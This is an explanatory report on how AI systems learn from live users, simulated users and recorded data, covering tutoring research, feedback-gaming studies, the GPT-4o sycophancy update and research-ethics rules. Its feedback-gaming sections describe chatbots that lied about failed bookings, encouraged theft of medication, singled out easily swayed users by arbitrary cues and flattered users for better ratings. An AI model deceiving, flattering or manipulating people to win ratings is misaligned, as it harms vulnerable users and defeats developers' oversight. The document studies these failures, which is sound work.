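# Why AI researchers avoid live experiments on people, and how simulated people and recorded data replace them

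## Three ways for an AI system to learn about people

Many AI systems interact with people, including chatbots, tutoring programs, recommenders, and robots that share a kitchen or a road with them. How well such a system works depends on how people respond to it. Its designers can seldom specify those responses in advance, so the system has to learn them from experience. It can learn from real people while interacting with them, from programs that simulate people, or from records of what people did in the past. Researchers often avoid the first approach because a system that is still learning makes mistakes, and the people it interacts with suffer the consequences.

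Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and reward. One example, a program that tutors children in mathematics, is enough to explain the terms.

### A tutor that can give a hint or the answer

When a pupil stuck on a fractions problem asks a tutoring program for help, the program can give a hint or the answer. The program is the *agent*, the AI system that acts. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose its next action, given what has happened so far. For example, a policy might be to give a hint after each of the first two wrong attempts, then the answer. A policy can also involve chance, such as giving a hint 80% of the time and the answer 20% of the time. Researchers write a policy as π(a | s), the probability of action a in situation s.

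The *reward* is the number that training tries to raise, such as a test score or a thumbs-up. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) is training by trial and reward: the agent acts, a reward follows, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that actions which led to higher reward become more likely. The algorithm aims at the total over the whole lesson. In the standard notation, which Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, set out, it looks for the policy with the highest

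J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ rₜ ],

the expected sum of the rewards r at every step t. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for slightly less. A hint that slows the pupil down now can therefore still win, if it pays off in the test at the end and if the test is part of the reward.

The second condition matters because a model trained for correctness will usually just give the full answer, as Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, a review of tutors built on large language models. In *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) report a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school pupils. Access to a plain GPT-4 assistant raised grades on practice problems by 48%, but when the researchers took it away, the same pupils scored 17% below pupils who had never had it. A second assistant,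 with prompts written to protect learning, raised practice grades by 127% and largely avoided the later loss. Both assistants would have scored well on a reward based only on practice grades.

Ruan, Nie and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning Tutor Better Supported Lower Performers in a Math Task*, built a real tutor of this kind, for children of about 9 to 12 learning about volume. It chose among a direct hint, a guided prompt, encouragement and a smiley face, on the basis of eight numbers that included the child's pre-test score, failed attempts and anxiety about mathematics. For each child the reward was:

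The score is the gain on the eight test items, minus 0.013 for each hint given, plus 0.1 for each reply the child marked helpful, minus 8 if the child quit.

If a child correctly answered three items they had missed before the lesson, received ten hints and marked two replies as helpful, the total would be 3 − 0.13 + 0.2 = 3.07. Quitting subtracts as much as the largest possible gain on the test adds. Ten clicks on "helpful" add as much as one more correct item. The researchers had to choose these weights, and different weights could have produced a different tutor.

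Nobody knows in advance whether a hint or a guided prompt will help an anxious nine-year-old who has failed twice more, so the agent has to try both. Trying actions with unknown results in order to learn from them is called *exploration*, and it takes many lessons. With two possible actions at each of ten points, a lesson can run in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways; with four actions, it can run in more than a million. Learning algorithms generalise from similar situations, so they don't need to try every path, but they do have to try some bad ones. Without prior knowledge, the usual kind of RL agent avoids a catastrophic action only after trying it, or one like it, and receiving the bad result. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) called this the fundamental problem with RL where safety is concerned.

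### Live pupils, simulated pupils and recorded lessons

In *live training*, the agent's current policy acts on real people, and an algorithm updates the policy based on their responses. The technical term is "online training", though "online" here does not refer to the internet. The great advantage of this method is that the responses are real. If a hint confuses children, their test scores will show it, even if the designers expected the hint to help.

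Training on real pupils is also slow and expensive, and few pupils are available. Ruan and colleagues trained their tutor live on 269 children, and after 28 updates the policy had still not settled. They blamed the small groups behind each update and a recruitment drive that kept changing which children joined. If a group happens to start with high test scores, it has little room to improve, so a good policy looks poor. *Auditing an Automatic Grading Model with deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) avoided live training because the agent would make many mistakes while it learned, and its bad revisions could hold a student back.

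A *simulated user* is a program that stands in for a person in training or testing. An AI tutor can be trained or tested on a simulated pupil, which today is often a language model told to behave like, say, a twelve-year-old who is bad at fractions. *Towards Valid Student Simulation with Large Language Models* (2026) lists scale, safety and variety as advantages. Simulated pupils are available at any hour, no child comes to harm, and designers can create kinds of learner that would be hard to recruit. But the responses are only as good as the program. Adak and colleagues warn that if a simulated pupil is easy to exploit, training rewards the tutor for the wrong thing and nobody notices. Ruan and colleagues first tried their algorithm on simulated children and found that a small policy could learn its task within a couple of hundred pupils, but a slightly larger number of real children was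 not enough.

An *offline dataset* is a fixed record of past interactions that the AI system cannot add to. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses one, a public collection of about 2,000 online conversations in which human tutors helped middle-school pupils with multiple-choice mathematics problems. They include mistakes that real children made, and a program can go through the conversations repeatedly without involving the children again.

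An AI system learning from recorded data cannot try something new and see how people respond. If the tutors in a record never gave the answer outright, the record contains no direct evidence of what happens when a tutor does. Records also tend to contain little data about any one person. *StudentSim* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used a large collection of essays by learners of English, in which the median learner had written three.

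### Why a person is unlike a chess board or a robot arm

The best-known successes of RL came in games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) introduced *AlphaZero*, a program that started with random moves and the rules of chess and improved by playing against itself. According to figures in *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy* (2025), it overtook Stockfish, then the best chess program, after about 44 million games, or some nine hours. Each game could start from the same position, and AlphaZero's blunders harmed no one. A program given the rules can also simulate the board perfectly, because the rules fully determine what each move does.

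A robot arm is harder to train because it moves in real time, wears out, and can break things. Engineers commonly train its policy in simulation and then move the policy to the physical machine, as *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes. They often use domain randomisation, varying simulator settings such as friction or weight so that the policy does not rely on one exact value. Some engineers train directly on the hardware, where they can return the arm to its starting position after every attempt. Apart from some wear, the arm responds the same way on the thousandth attempt as on the first.

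Once a child has seen the answer to a problem, an AI tutor can no longer find out what a hint would have done for that child at that moment, so it has to compare different children, who differ in many other ways. The tutor's actions also affect how a child behaves later. For example, a child who was given three answers in a row may ask for the fourth without trying. The tutor also can't observe what a child knows and has to infer it from the child's responses. *Reinforcement Learning for Education* (2021), which treats the pupil as part of the agent's "environment", counts this among the main difficulties.

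The experiment may also change the person. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 adults, in sessions of about fifteen minutes. In the better controlled of its two trials on fractions, one group had an AI assistant for eleven problems and then lost it without warning. That group solved 71% of the last three problems, against 77% for people who had worked alone throughout. The drop was concentrated among those who said they had mainly asked for answers, who solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. People chose how to use the assistant, so the comparison between hints and answers shows only a correlation. The overall difference, though, is between randomly assigned groups. It is modest, and nobody has shown how long it lasts, but it appeared after one short session with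 an assistant that made almost no errors. An agent still learning by trial and error would make many more.

### The argument for learning from records

Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023) argue in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning* that an agent should learn about people from an offline dataset of their interactions with one another. They consider tasks in which a person and an agent cooperate, and the person does not perform very well because of bias or lack of information. An agent that assumes its partner will act sensibly is no use in these tasks, so it has to learn from what people really do. Experimenting on people live is "potentially unsafe", they write, and a faithful simulator is "often impractical" because people have too many cognitive biases for a designer to write a rule for each. They tested their approach in a cooperative cooking game.

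Ruling out the alternatives doesn't establish that records are good enough. Hong and colleagues address this with a separate claim, that RL can combine parts of different recorded episodes into behaviour that nobody in the records displayed. For the tutor, one lesson might show that a certain hint gets pupils to draw a diagram, and another that pupils with a diagram go on to solve the problem. Together, these lessons support using the hint, even though no single lesson goes from the hint to the solution.

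The qualifications in both premises matter. The danger of a live experiment depends largely on what the agent can do. Ruan and colleagues report that throughout live training, the children with the AI tutor did at least as well on average as the control group. Their tutor could only choose among messages that educators had written, so a mistake such as sending a smiley face at the wrong moment would do little harm. A chatbot that can write anything to anyone has no such limit on the harm it could do.

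The premise that simulating people is impractical is now more dated than the other premise. Hong and colleagues were writing about simulators designed by hand. Yang and colleagues have since trained simulated pupils on the records of individual learners, and these reproduced the learners' behaviour better than GPT-5.4 did when told to play the same people. This weakens the premise, but it also makes simulation less distinct from the use of records, since a simulator built from records has no direct evidence about situations missing from them. Saunders and colleagues raised another difficulty in 2017, which is that it is hard to simulate how a person will change strategy in response to an AI system. They started from much the same two premises as Hong and colleagues but concluded that a human overseer should block dangerous actions while the agent trains.

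### Training on people and testing on people

The argument is about training; testing on people has its own risks and remedies. During live training the policy keeps changing, so nobody can check beforehand what it will do with the two-hundredth pupil. Exploration deliberately exposes some pupils to actions whose effects are unknown, and if the reward is flawed, each update can push the policy further towards exploiting the flaw. In a test, the policy can stay fixed. Researchers can read samples of its output first, tell participants what to expect, set the number of participants in advance and compare them with a control group. Tests can still do harm. In the experiments of Bastani and of Liu, which were both tests, some participants ended up worse at the task than the control group. But harm in a test does not change what the system does to the next person.

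Tests also allow precautions that would be hard to maintain through a long training run. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, Google's LearnLM team and Eedi (2025) tried an AI tutor on 165 consenting pupils in five British schools, and human tutors read every message before it was sent. They approved 76.4% of the messages with no more than two characters changed, and a later review of 3,617 drafts found five factual errors and nothing harmful. Seventeen tutors could review that many messages, but not anything close to the 44 million games AlphaZero played in training.

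Researchers can also combine the sources and involve real people mostly at the end. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, first ran a pilot study of a system that picks practice problems for pupils learning to program. They used the pilot's records to calibrate a model of how pupils improve. The system chose each problem by simulating many possible sequences on that model and picking the first problem in the best one. They then ran a five-month randomised trial in ten Taipei high schools, with informed consent and approval from an ethics board. Among the 770 pupils in the analysis, those with the adaptive system scored 0.15 standard deviations higher on an exam taken without AI help than those who worked through a fixed sequence.

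That last figure could not have come from the records or the simulation. Adak and colleagues argue that a claim about learning needs evidence from real learners. Of the 88 tutoring studies they coded, 34 measured a later outcome for the learner or the task.

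## How training on live users can harm them

An agent that trains on live users can treat some of them badly while it finds out what works. It can also learn to get good ratings by harmful means, cause harm that appears only after users have given their ratings, or change what people believe and want. More data gradually reduces mistakes that come from inexperience, but if the ratings reward the wrong behavior, more data only makes the agent better at earning them.

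### Bad treatment during exploration

Suppose a tutoring program has two hints for the same problem. 60% of pupils solve it with one hint and 50% with the other, but nobody knows this yet. By the usual statistical standards (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the program has to try each hint on almost 400 pupils. About 40 of those who get the weaker hint will fail a problem they would have solved with the better one. An algorithm that moves pupils to the better hint as the evidence comes in can reduce that number, but some pupils will still fail because they got the weaker hint.

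Companies routinely expose users to this kind of harm, whatever those users have consented to. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an A/B test in which Meta randomly gave users of its chatbot one of three models. Each model answered at least a million prompts, and one had scored 16% below the standard model on the company's automatic measure of helpfulness.

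A chatbot explores by varying its replies, because it chooses words partly at random. If a user happens to like a harmful reply, training makes the chatbot more likely to give similar replies to other people.

### The arithmetic of rare harm

Serious harm is usually rare, which makes it expensive to rule out. Let p be the chance that one exposure to the system harms someone. If exposures are independent, the chance of seeing no case in n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that a harm is rarer than 1 in 10,000, researchers need enough clean exposures that such a run would be unlikely (5% or less) if the rate really were 1 in 10,000:

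(1 − 0.0001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ 29,956.

To show with 95% confidence that a system harms people in fewer than 1 in 10,000 exposures, researchers need about 30,000 exposures with no harm (n ≈ 3/p, where p is the harm rate). But if the true rate is exactly 1 in 10,000, those exposures harm three people on average, and there is a 95% chance that they harm at least one. The researchers would discover that the system falls short of their standard by harming users.

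This calculation assumes that researchers notice every case of harm. If they notice only half, they need 60,000 exposures, which at the same rate would harm six people. The calculation also applies to a single fixed policy, whereas live training changes the policy with each update. The mathematics tutor built by Ruan and colleagues went through 28 updates. Checking every version with 30,000 lessons would have taken 840,000 lessons, and the study had 269 children.

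In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. In 0.048% of them, the user seemed to have taken on a false belief with the chatbot's help, and in some cases had ended a relationship or confronted a supposed conspirator because of it. In 0.018%, the user had acted on the chatbot's advice or sent a message it had written, and typically regretted it afterwards. At these rates, a pilot of 1,000 conversations would have a 62% chance of containing no such false beliefs and an 84% chance of containing no such actions. At 100 million conversations a day, a volume that Sharma and colleagues use for illustration, there would be about 48,000 cases of the false beliefs and 18,000 of the actions daily.

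They think the true rates are probably higher, because people who regret something rarely go back to tell the chatbot. But transcripts can't show what these users would have believed or done without the chatbot.

### Feedback gaming

*Feedback gaming* means getting good ratings from people by harmful or deceptive means. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests whether it emerges from ordinary training. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that had already been through safety training, and placed it in four settings.

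In the therapy setting, a user describes a problem such as drinking, gambling or violence, and wants to carry on with it. In the booking setting, the user asks for a flight, hotel, restaurant or event, but the booking tool always fails, and the user cannot see the failure. In the advice setting, the user is unsure whether to try something risky, such as gambling or neglecting medication, makes a decision and then continues the conversation. In the political setting, the user asks a question that reveals their politics. Another language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote roughly 128,000 opening situations for the conversations.

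All the ratings came from a language model, which played the user and scored each reply from 1 to 10. The researchers averaged the possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. They counted the top sixteenth of conversations as a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth as a thumbs-down, and left out the rest. They used this indirect method because real users give a thumbs-up only now and then, and the simulated users were very bad at imitating that.

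Training ran in rounds, as live training does, but with simulated users in place of real ones. In each round, the chatbot held a new batch of conversations and the simulated users rated them. An algorithm called KTO, which can learn from good and bad examples that don't come in pairs, then made replies like the thumbs-up ones more likely and those like the thumbs-down ones less likely. This repeated with the updated chatbot until the ratings stopped rising.

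Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. In the therapy setting, the chatbot began to encourage whatever the user wanted to do. When a simulated pharmacist was thinking of selling medication from her pharmacy to pay for lottery tickets, the chatbot called the plan clever and told her how to replace the stock so that nobody would notice. In the booking setting, it told users that failed bookings had gone through, or questioned whether they should travel at all. In the advice setting, it left out the risks, and many more of the simulated users went ahead. It already agreed with users' politics before training, and afterwards it agreed with even the most extreme views. Larger models from another family, Google's Gemma 2, also became much more harmful.

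In these runs, every simulated user was "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could win a good rating from them. This seems unrealistic for people seeking help, so the researchers repeated the therapy setting with users who mostly rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to identify them and give them harmful encouragement, while treating everyone else properly.

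The chatbot could identify gameable users from background notes that described them as easily convinced. In a follow-up with equal numbers of gameable and other users, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, red or blue, and the chatbot learned to use this arbitrary cue instead. When the notes and opening messages were identical, it had to identify gameable users during the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

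Average scores don't reveal this sort of targeting. The chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as before training on standard tests of toxicity and sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery).

Two remedies did less than the researchers expected. The first mixed ordinary safety data into every round of training, up to three-quarters of the material. This barely reduced the harm in the therapy setting but improved the benchmark scores, so the chatbot looked safer than it was. The second used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking setting the chatbot stopped inventing successful bookings, which users would have discovered anyway, and began talking people out of booking, which is harder to detect. A filter removes the blatant cases and leaves the borderline ones, and in some settings the chatbot learned plainly harmful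 behaviour from those alone.

Reading the chatbot's reasoning was not much of a safeguard either. When the researchers let it reason privately before replying, it almost always justified the harmful reply as good for the user.

The experiment's main limit, which Williams and colleagues discuss, is that its users were simulated. They judged that running it on real users would be very costly and might be unethical. The experiment shows a mechanism but doesn't measure how often it operates in practice. Some details were also unrealistic, such as a booking tool that never works and risky choices that reliably turn out to be enjoyable. The researchers reply that their result needs only a small minority of people to give ratings like those of the simulated users. That is a fair point about the users, but it doesn't settle whether a company's training, with its other reward signals and its reviewers,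 would produce the same result.

### Evidence from real ratings

Meta's experiment comes closest to a test on real people. Users of its chatbot can give a message a heart, called a Love reaction, and do this for about one message in a thousand. Han and colleagues trained a model on a million recorded examples to predict which replies would get a heart. They then used its prediction as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tried giving it no weight, a little weight and a lot.

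In the A/B test, hearts rose by 9.7% with the low weight and by 28% with the high one, or about 280 extra hearts per million messages. They rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The replies became more cheerful, and the chatbot began to say goodbye when nobody was leaving. The share of replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, because people tend to give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat and the predictor had learned this pattern. The predictor also gave lower scores to proper refusals and was poor at telling true answers from false ones.

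This is a mild case of feedback gaming with real users, since an unwanted goodbye is much less harmful than advice on stealing medication. Han and colleagues broke the results down by type of conversation. To look for the targeting that Williams and colleagues found, they would have to break them down by type of user, paying particular attention to vulnerable people.

Sharma and colleagues studied a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that Claude's users had rated thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They identified those where the chatbot might distort a user's view of reality, make moral judgements for them or take over personal decisions. All three kinds got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. This is a correlation, and it covers only people who chose to leave a rating. Anthropic's preference model, which predicts which replies people will prefer and supplies a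 reward in training, was more neutral. When the researchers used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies to prompts that invited this kind of behaviour, the share of replies that showed the behaviour hardly changed.

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined how much people favour agreement itself, using three collections of human choices between replies. For each collection, they subtracted the share of cases where people preferred the less agreeable reply from the share where they preferred the more agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Much of it came from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate.

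There were exceptions. When users made moral claims that the researchers' grader judged invalid, the difference was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors vote on replies, but −2.3 points in Community Alignment, whose paid raters come from five countries. Of the three collections, only Chatbot Arena has ordinary users rating freely, so it is the closest to the data a company would gather from a live product.

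A small preference can still have a large effect once a model trains on it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) links flaws in human feedback to a tilt in the reward, and reports that the tilt predicts which way the model's behaviour will move. A standard formula shows how. Training of this type usually includes a penalty, of strength β, for moving away from the original model π₀. The best policy under that penalty gives each reply a probability proportional to

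π₀(reply) × exp(reward / β).

Suppose the original model agrees with the user 20% of the time, and agreeing replies earn slightly more reward than any others. If that bonus equals β, the weight of the penalty, the trained model agrees about 40% of the time. If the developers cut β to a third of that value, the model agrees 83% of the time, although the raters' preference has not changed.

Sycophancy also comes from other parts of training, and ratings may not be its main source. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three small open models after each stage of training. When the models had learned only from text and example replies, their sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they would be after preference training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. So a developer who threw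 out every user rating would probably still have a sycophantic model. But the preference training used fixed sets of paired replies, so we can't infer from it what happens when a company adds thumbs-up from its own users to the reward.

### Harm that appears after the rating

People who rate advice immediately are rating the outcome they expect. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this by treating an immediate rating as a reflection of the eventual outcome's expected value to the user, given what the user believes after the conversation. But the user needs that expected value to be high given the facts. An agent can raise the rating by improving the outcome or by making the user too optimistic, and the rating does not distinguish between the two.

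Researchers trained two versions of a shopping assistant, one on ratings given at the end of the conversation and the other on ratings given after the rater had seen how the purchase turned out. A language model simulated the raters for both versions, but 200 real people then tested the trained assistants. They had to find a product that met a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and rated the assistant out of 5 before and after learning whether they had succeeded.

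| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Participants who regretted their choice | 64% | 23% |

The first rating alone would have shown no real difference between the two, or slightly favored the worse one. The experiment revealed which was worse within minutes, but in Bastani and colleagues' field experiment with pupils, the problem became clear only after the plain GPT-4 assistant was taken away.

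Waiting helps only if people recognise the harm. In the ratings that Sharma and colleagues studied, users who had acted on the chatbot's advice, and often showed signs of regret, gave far fewer thumbs-up than average. Users who had adopted false beliefs, most of whom still held them, gave more than average.

The wording of the question also affects which answers people prefer. In *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), a study of how people take personal questions to chatbots, participants who gave their immediate preference favoured the original models' answers over those of retrained versions. When the researchers asked them to consider self-discovery, they chose the retrained versions more often, though not significantly more than half the time.

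### Lasting change in beliefs and wants

Williams and colleagues distinguish feedback gaming from what other researchers call feedback tampering, where the system changes the person more deeply, for instance by altering their preferences. Tampering is harder to detect from ratings. If a chatbot teaches people to want flattery, they will sincerely rate flattery highly.

Short experiments show that a chatbot can shift people's judgement. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. After eight exchanges, those who used the sycophantic one rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale than the others did, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated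 its replies as 9% better, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. The version published in *Science* in 2026 covers three experiments with 2,405 people. The experiments measured what people thought and intended immediately after a conversation, so they do not show that the effects last.

Longer studies have begun to appear. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), researchers randomly assigned 1,400 American adults to a sycophantic, challenging or neutral chatbot, or to no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations with it about personal decisions over three weeks. Ratings of a chatbot would not detect the effect described in the title, because it concerns how people experience one another. The researchers chose situations in which the user was doing something unwise, so the effect may well be smaller in everyday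 use.

*LLMs as Oracles* shows why such trends call for caution. Over three weeks, people with a sycophantic chatbot increasingly turned to it for answers about themselves and their lives. Their increase was statistically significant, while the increase among people with a balanced chatbot was not. But a direct comparison found no significant difference between the two groups' trends, so the result does not establish that sycophancy had an effect.

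Measuring what a person will want a year from now is even harder, and researchers mostly study this by modeling how preferences change in simulated people.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of training on user ratings going wrong is an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI gives its account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

OpenAI produced its updates by training a base model on examples of good replies and then applying reinforcement learning, with rewards from several sources. For this update, the developers added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, and made changes related to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

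In review, the new model did well on the automated tests, none of which specifically measured sycophancy. The small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their concerns against the good test results and decided to launch the model.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new model flattered people, but it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy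 in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI used user ratings in a training run, then tested the resulting model and released it as a finished version. This differs from continuous live training, such as the coding company Cursor's updates to a model from live use, because ChatGPT did not adjust itself with each new thumbs-up. Several things also changed at once, so the case does not isolate the effect of the ratings. OpenAI says only that user feedback can favour more agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift.

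The A/B test was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured whether users liked the model, and users like sycophantic models too easily. OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. How much the second promise helps depends on how the company measures satisfaction. Counting returning users would not be enough, because Cheng and colleagues found that people are more willing to return to a sycophantic chatbot. At Meta, too, new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active a week later, and the chatbot had learned to say goodbye from training on hearts.

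### Recorded ratings can carry the same fault

OpenAI and Meta both trained on ratings that people had already given. Learning from a record spares people the model's trial and error, and it avoids the feedback loop in Williams and colleagues' experiment, where the chatbot got fresh ratings for each new behaviour it tried. But the record still includes any hearts people gave to goodbyes or thumbs-up they gave to flattery, and a model trained on it will learn from those ratings. Meta's predictor of hearts stood in for the user during training, and the chatbot learned to exploit a weakness in the predictor before any user in the A/B test had seen the chatbot.

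Developers can at least read recorded data before training on it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest sorting preference data by whether the user's claim was valid, and rebalancing it where correction is needed. This helps with ratings that a careful reader can see are wrong, but it can't supply facts the rater didn't know at the time. If a shopper gave five stars before switching the television on, nothing in the conversation will show that the screen was not 8K. The developers would have to find out another way, such as checking whether the shopper returned it.

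## What ethics rules and law require of experiments on people

University researchers normally need parental consent and an ethics board's approval to test a new tutoring program on children. A company often needs neither to test a new version of its chatbot on a million adults. This difference comes from how the rules define research and whom they cover, rather than from how much harm each experiment could do.

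### Consent, risk and independent review

The American rules grew out of medical scandals. From 1932 to 1972, the US Public Health Service followed some 400 Black men with syphilis in Tuskegee, Alabama, to see how the disease progressed. It deceived them about the purpose of the study and kept them from treatment, even after penicillin became the standard cure. After the press exposed the study, Congress set up a national commission, whose *Belmont Report* (1979) is still the usual starting point for research ethics in the United States.

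The report derives a practical duty from each of its three principles. *Respect for persons* means people decide what happens to them, so researchers must obtain informed consent. They must explain the study, make sure people understand it, and not pressure them to take part. *Beneficence* means researchers must weigh the risks against the benefits to participants and society. *Justice* means researchers may not choose people just because they are poor, ill or easy to reach.

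The Common Rule, a regulation that some twenty federal departments and agencies share, turns these duties into law. An institutional review board must approve a study before it begins. The board has at least five members, including one who is not a scientist and one from outside the institution. To approve a study, it must find that the researchers have kept the risks as low as they can, and that the remaining risks are reasonable given the likely benefits and the importance of the knowledge.

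Under the rule, boards should ignore the long-range effects of applying a study's findings, such as effects on public policy. So a board reviewing an experiment on AI persuasion considers how the experiment would affect participants, but not how a propagandist might use the results.

A board can waive consent only if the study involves no more than minimal risk, which is roughly the risk of everyday life. The study must also be impracticable without the waiver, and the waiver must not harm people's rights or welfare. Where appropriate, the researchers must inform people afterwards. The *Belmont Report* similarly allows studies that hide something from participants only if the study truly needs it, the researchers conceal no serious risk, and they have a plan for telling people later.

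Research on normal teaching methods in schools is exempt from many of these requirements if it is unlikely to hold pupils back. A comparison of two ordinary worksheets would probably qualify, but training a tutoring agent on live pupils would be less likely to, because the agent's policy keeps changing.

### Why product tests often fall outside the rules

The Common Rule covers research that a participating federal agency carries out or pays for. Many universities apply it to all their research, and the Food and Drug Administration has similar rules for trials of drugs and medical devices, whoever funds them. But neither set of rules usually applies when a company tests a chatbot with its own money. Maryland is an exception because state law extends the federal rules to all research on people there.

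The definition of research also excludes many product tests. The Common Rule defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to "generalizable knowledge", while a company that runs an A/B test on a page is trying to learn about its own product. The company still has to obey privacy and consumer protection laws, but those laws rarely require an independent board to review each test.

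Facebook's emotional contagion study made this gap widely known (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014, *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*). For one week in January 2012, Facebook changed what 689,003 users saw in their News Feed. For some users, it left out some of their friends' posts that contained positive words, and for others, some of those that contained negative words. It then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts.

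When users saw fewer positive posts in their feeds, the share of positive words they wrote fell by about 0.1 percentage points, and the share of negative words rose by 0.04. Hiding negative posts had the opposite effect. These changes are tiny, and word counts are a rough guide to how people feel. But Kramer and colleagues pointed out that effects this small would still add up to hundreds of thousands of emotional expressions a day across Facebook.

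None of the users knew about the experiment. The paper treated their acceptance of Facebook's data use policy at sign-up as informed consent. Guillory and Hancock had worked on the study at Cornell University, but Cornell's board decided that it did not need to review the project because Facebook had run the experiment for its own purposes. After a public outcry, the journal published an expression of concern. The journal acknowledged that the Common Rule did not apply to Facebook, but said that the company's methods may not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out.

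The outcry came after the results were published, more than two years after the experiment. If Facebook had kept the results private, the experiment would have affected users in the same way, but they probably would never have heard about it. Rules that depend on whether a study seeks general knowledge therefore put the most pressure on companies that share what they learn.

### The Zurich experiment on r/changemyview

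An ethics committee advised the University of Zurich researchers who ran an experiment on Reddit, but they did not have to follow its advice. The experiment took place on the forum r/changemyview, where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to the University of Lausanne website Synopsis, the researchers secretly posted AI-written comments in more than 1,000 discussions from November 2024 to March 2025. heise online's *Unwanted AI experiment on Reddit* reports that the researchers said they had created 13 accounts for this.

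The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the researchers compared a generic model, a model trained on the forum's style, and a personalised one. For the personalised comments, another language model read a poster's Reddit history and guessed their age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics. The researchers falsely told this model that the users had given informed consent, and instructed it to "not worry about ethical implications or privacy concerns".

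The accounts also had invented identities. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes comments written as if by a male survivor of statutory rape, a Black man critical of Black Lives Matter, and a worker at a domestic violence shelter. Other invented identities included doctors, lawyers, veterans, and a former surrogate mother who argued against a ban on paid surrogacy.

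The researchers said they had checked every comment by hand for harm, so a person had approved the story of the rape survivor. Human review of each message worked well in the LearnLM trial with British pupils, but it only protects people from what the reviewers regard as harm.

Before the experiment, the ethics committee of Zurich's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences called the project "exceptionally challenging". According to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, the committee advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers did not inform the users and broke the forum's ban on undisclosed AI comments.

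They could do so because the committee's assessments are only recommendations. Swiss federal law requires approval from an ethics committee for research on disease and on the structure and function of the human body, which does not include a study of online arguments. The university said the researchers themselves were responsible for carrying out the project. The forum's moderators also complained that the team had switched to personalised arguments without another review.

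The researchers contacted the moderators only after they finished collecting data. In Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, they apologise for breaking the rules but argue that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible and that the subject was important enough to justify it. The moderators filed a complaint. The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but at first defended publication, arguing that the risks were minimal and the insights important.

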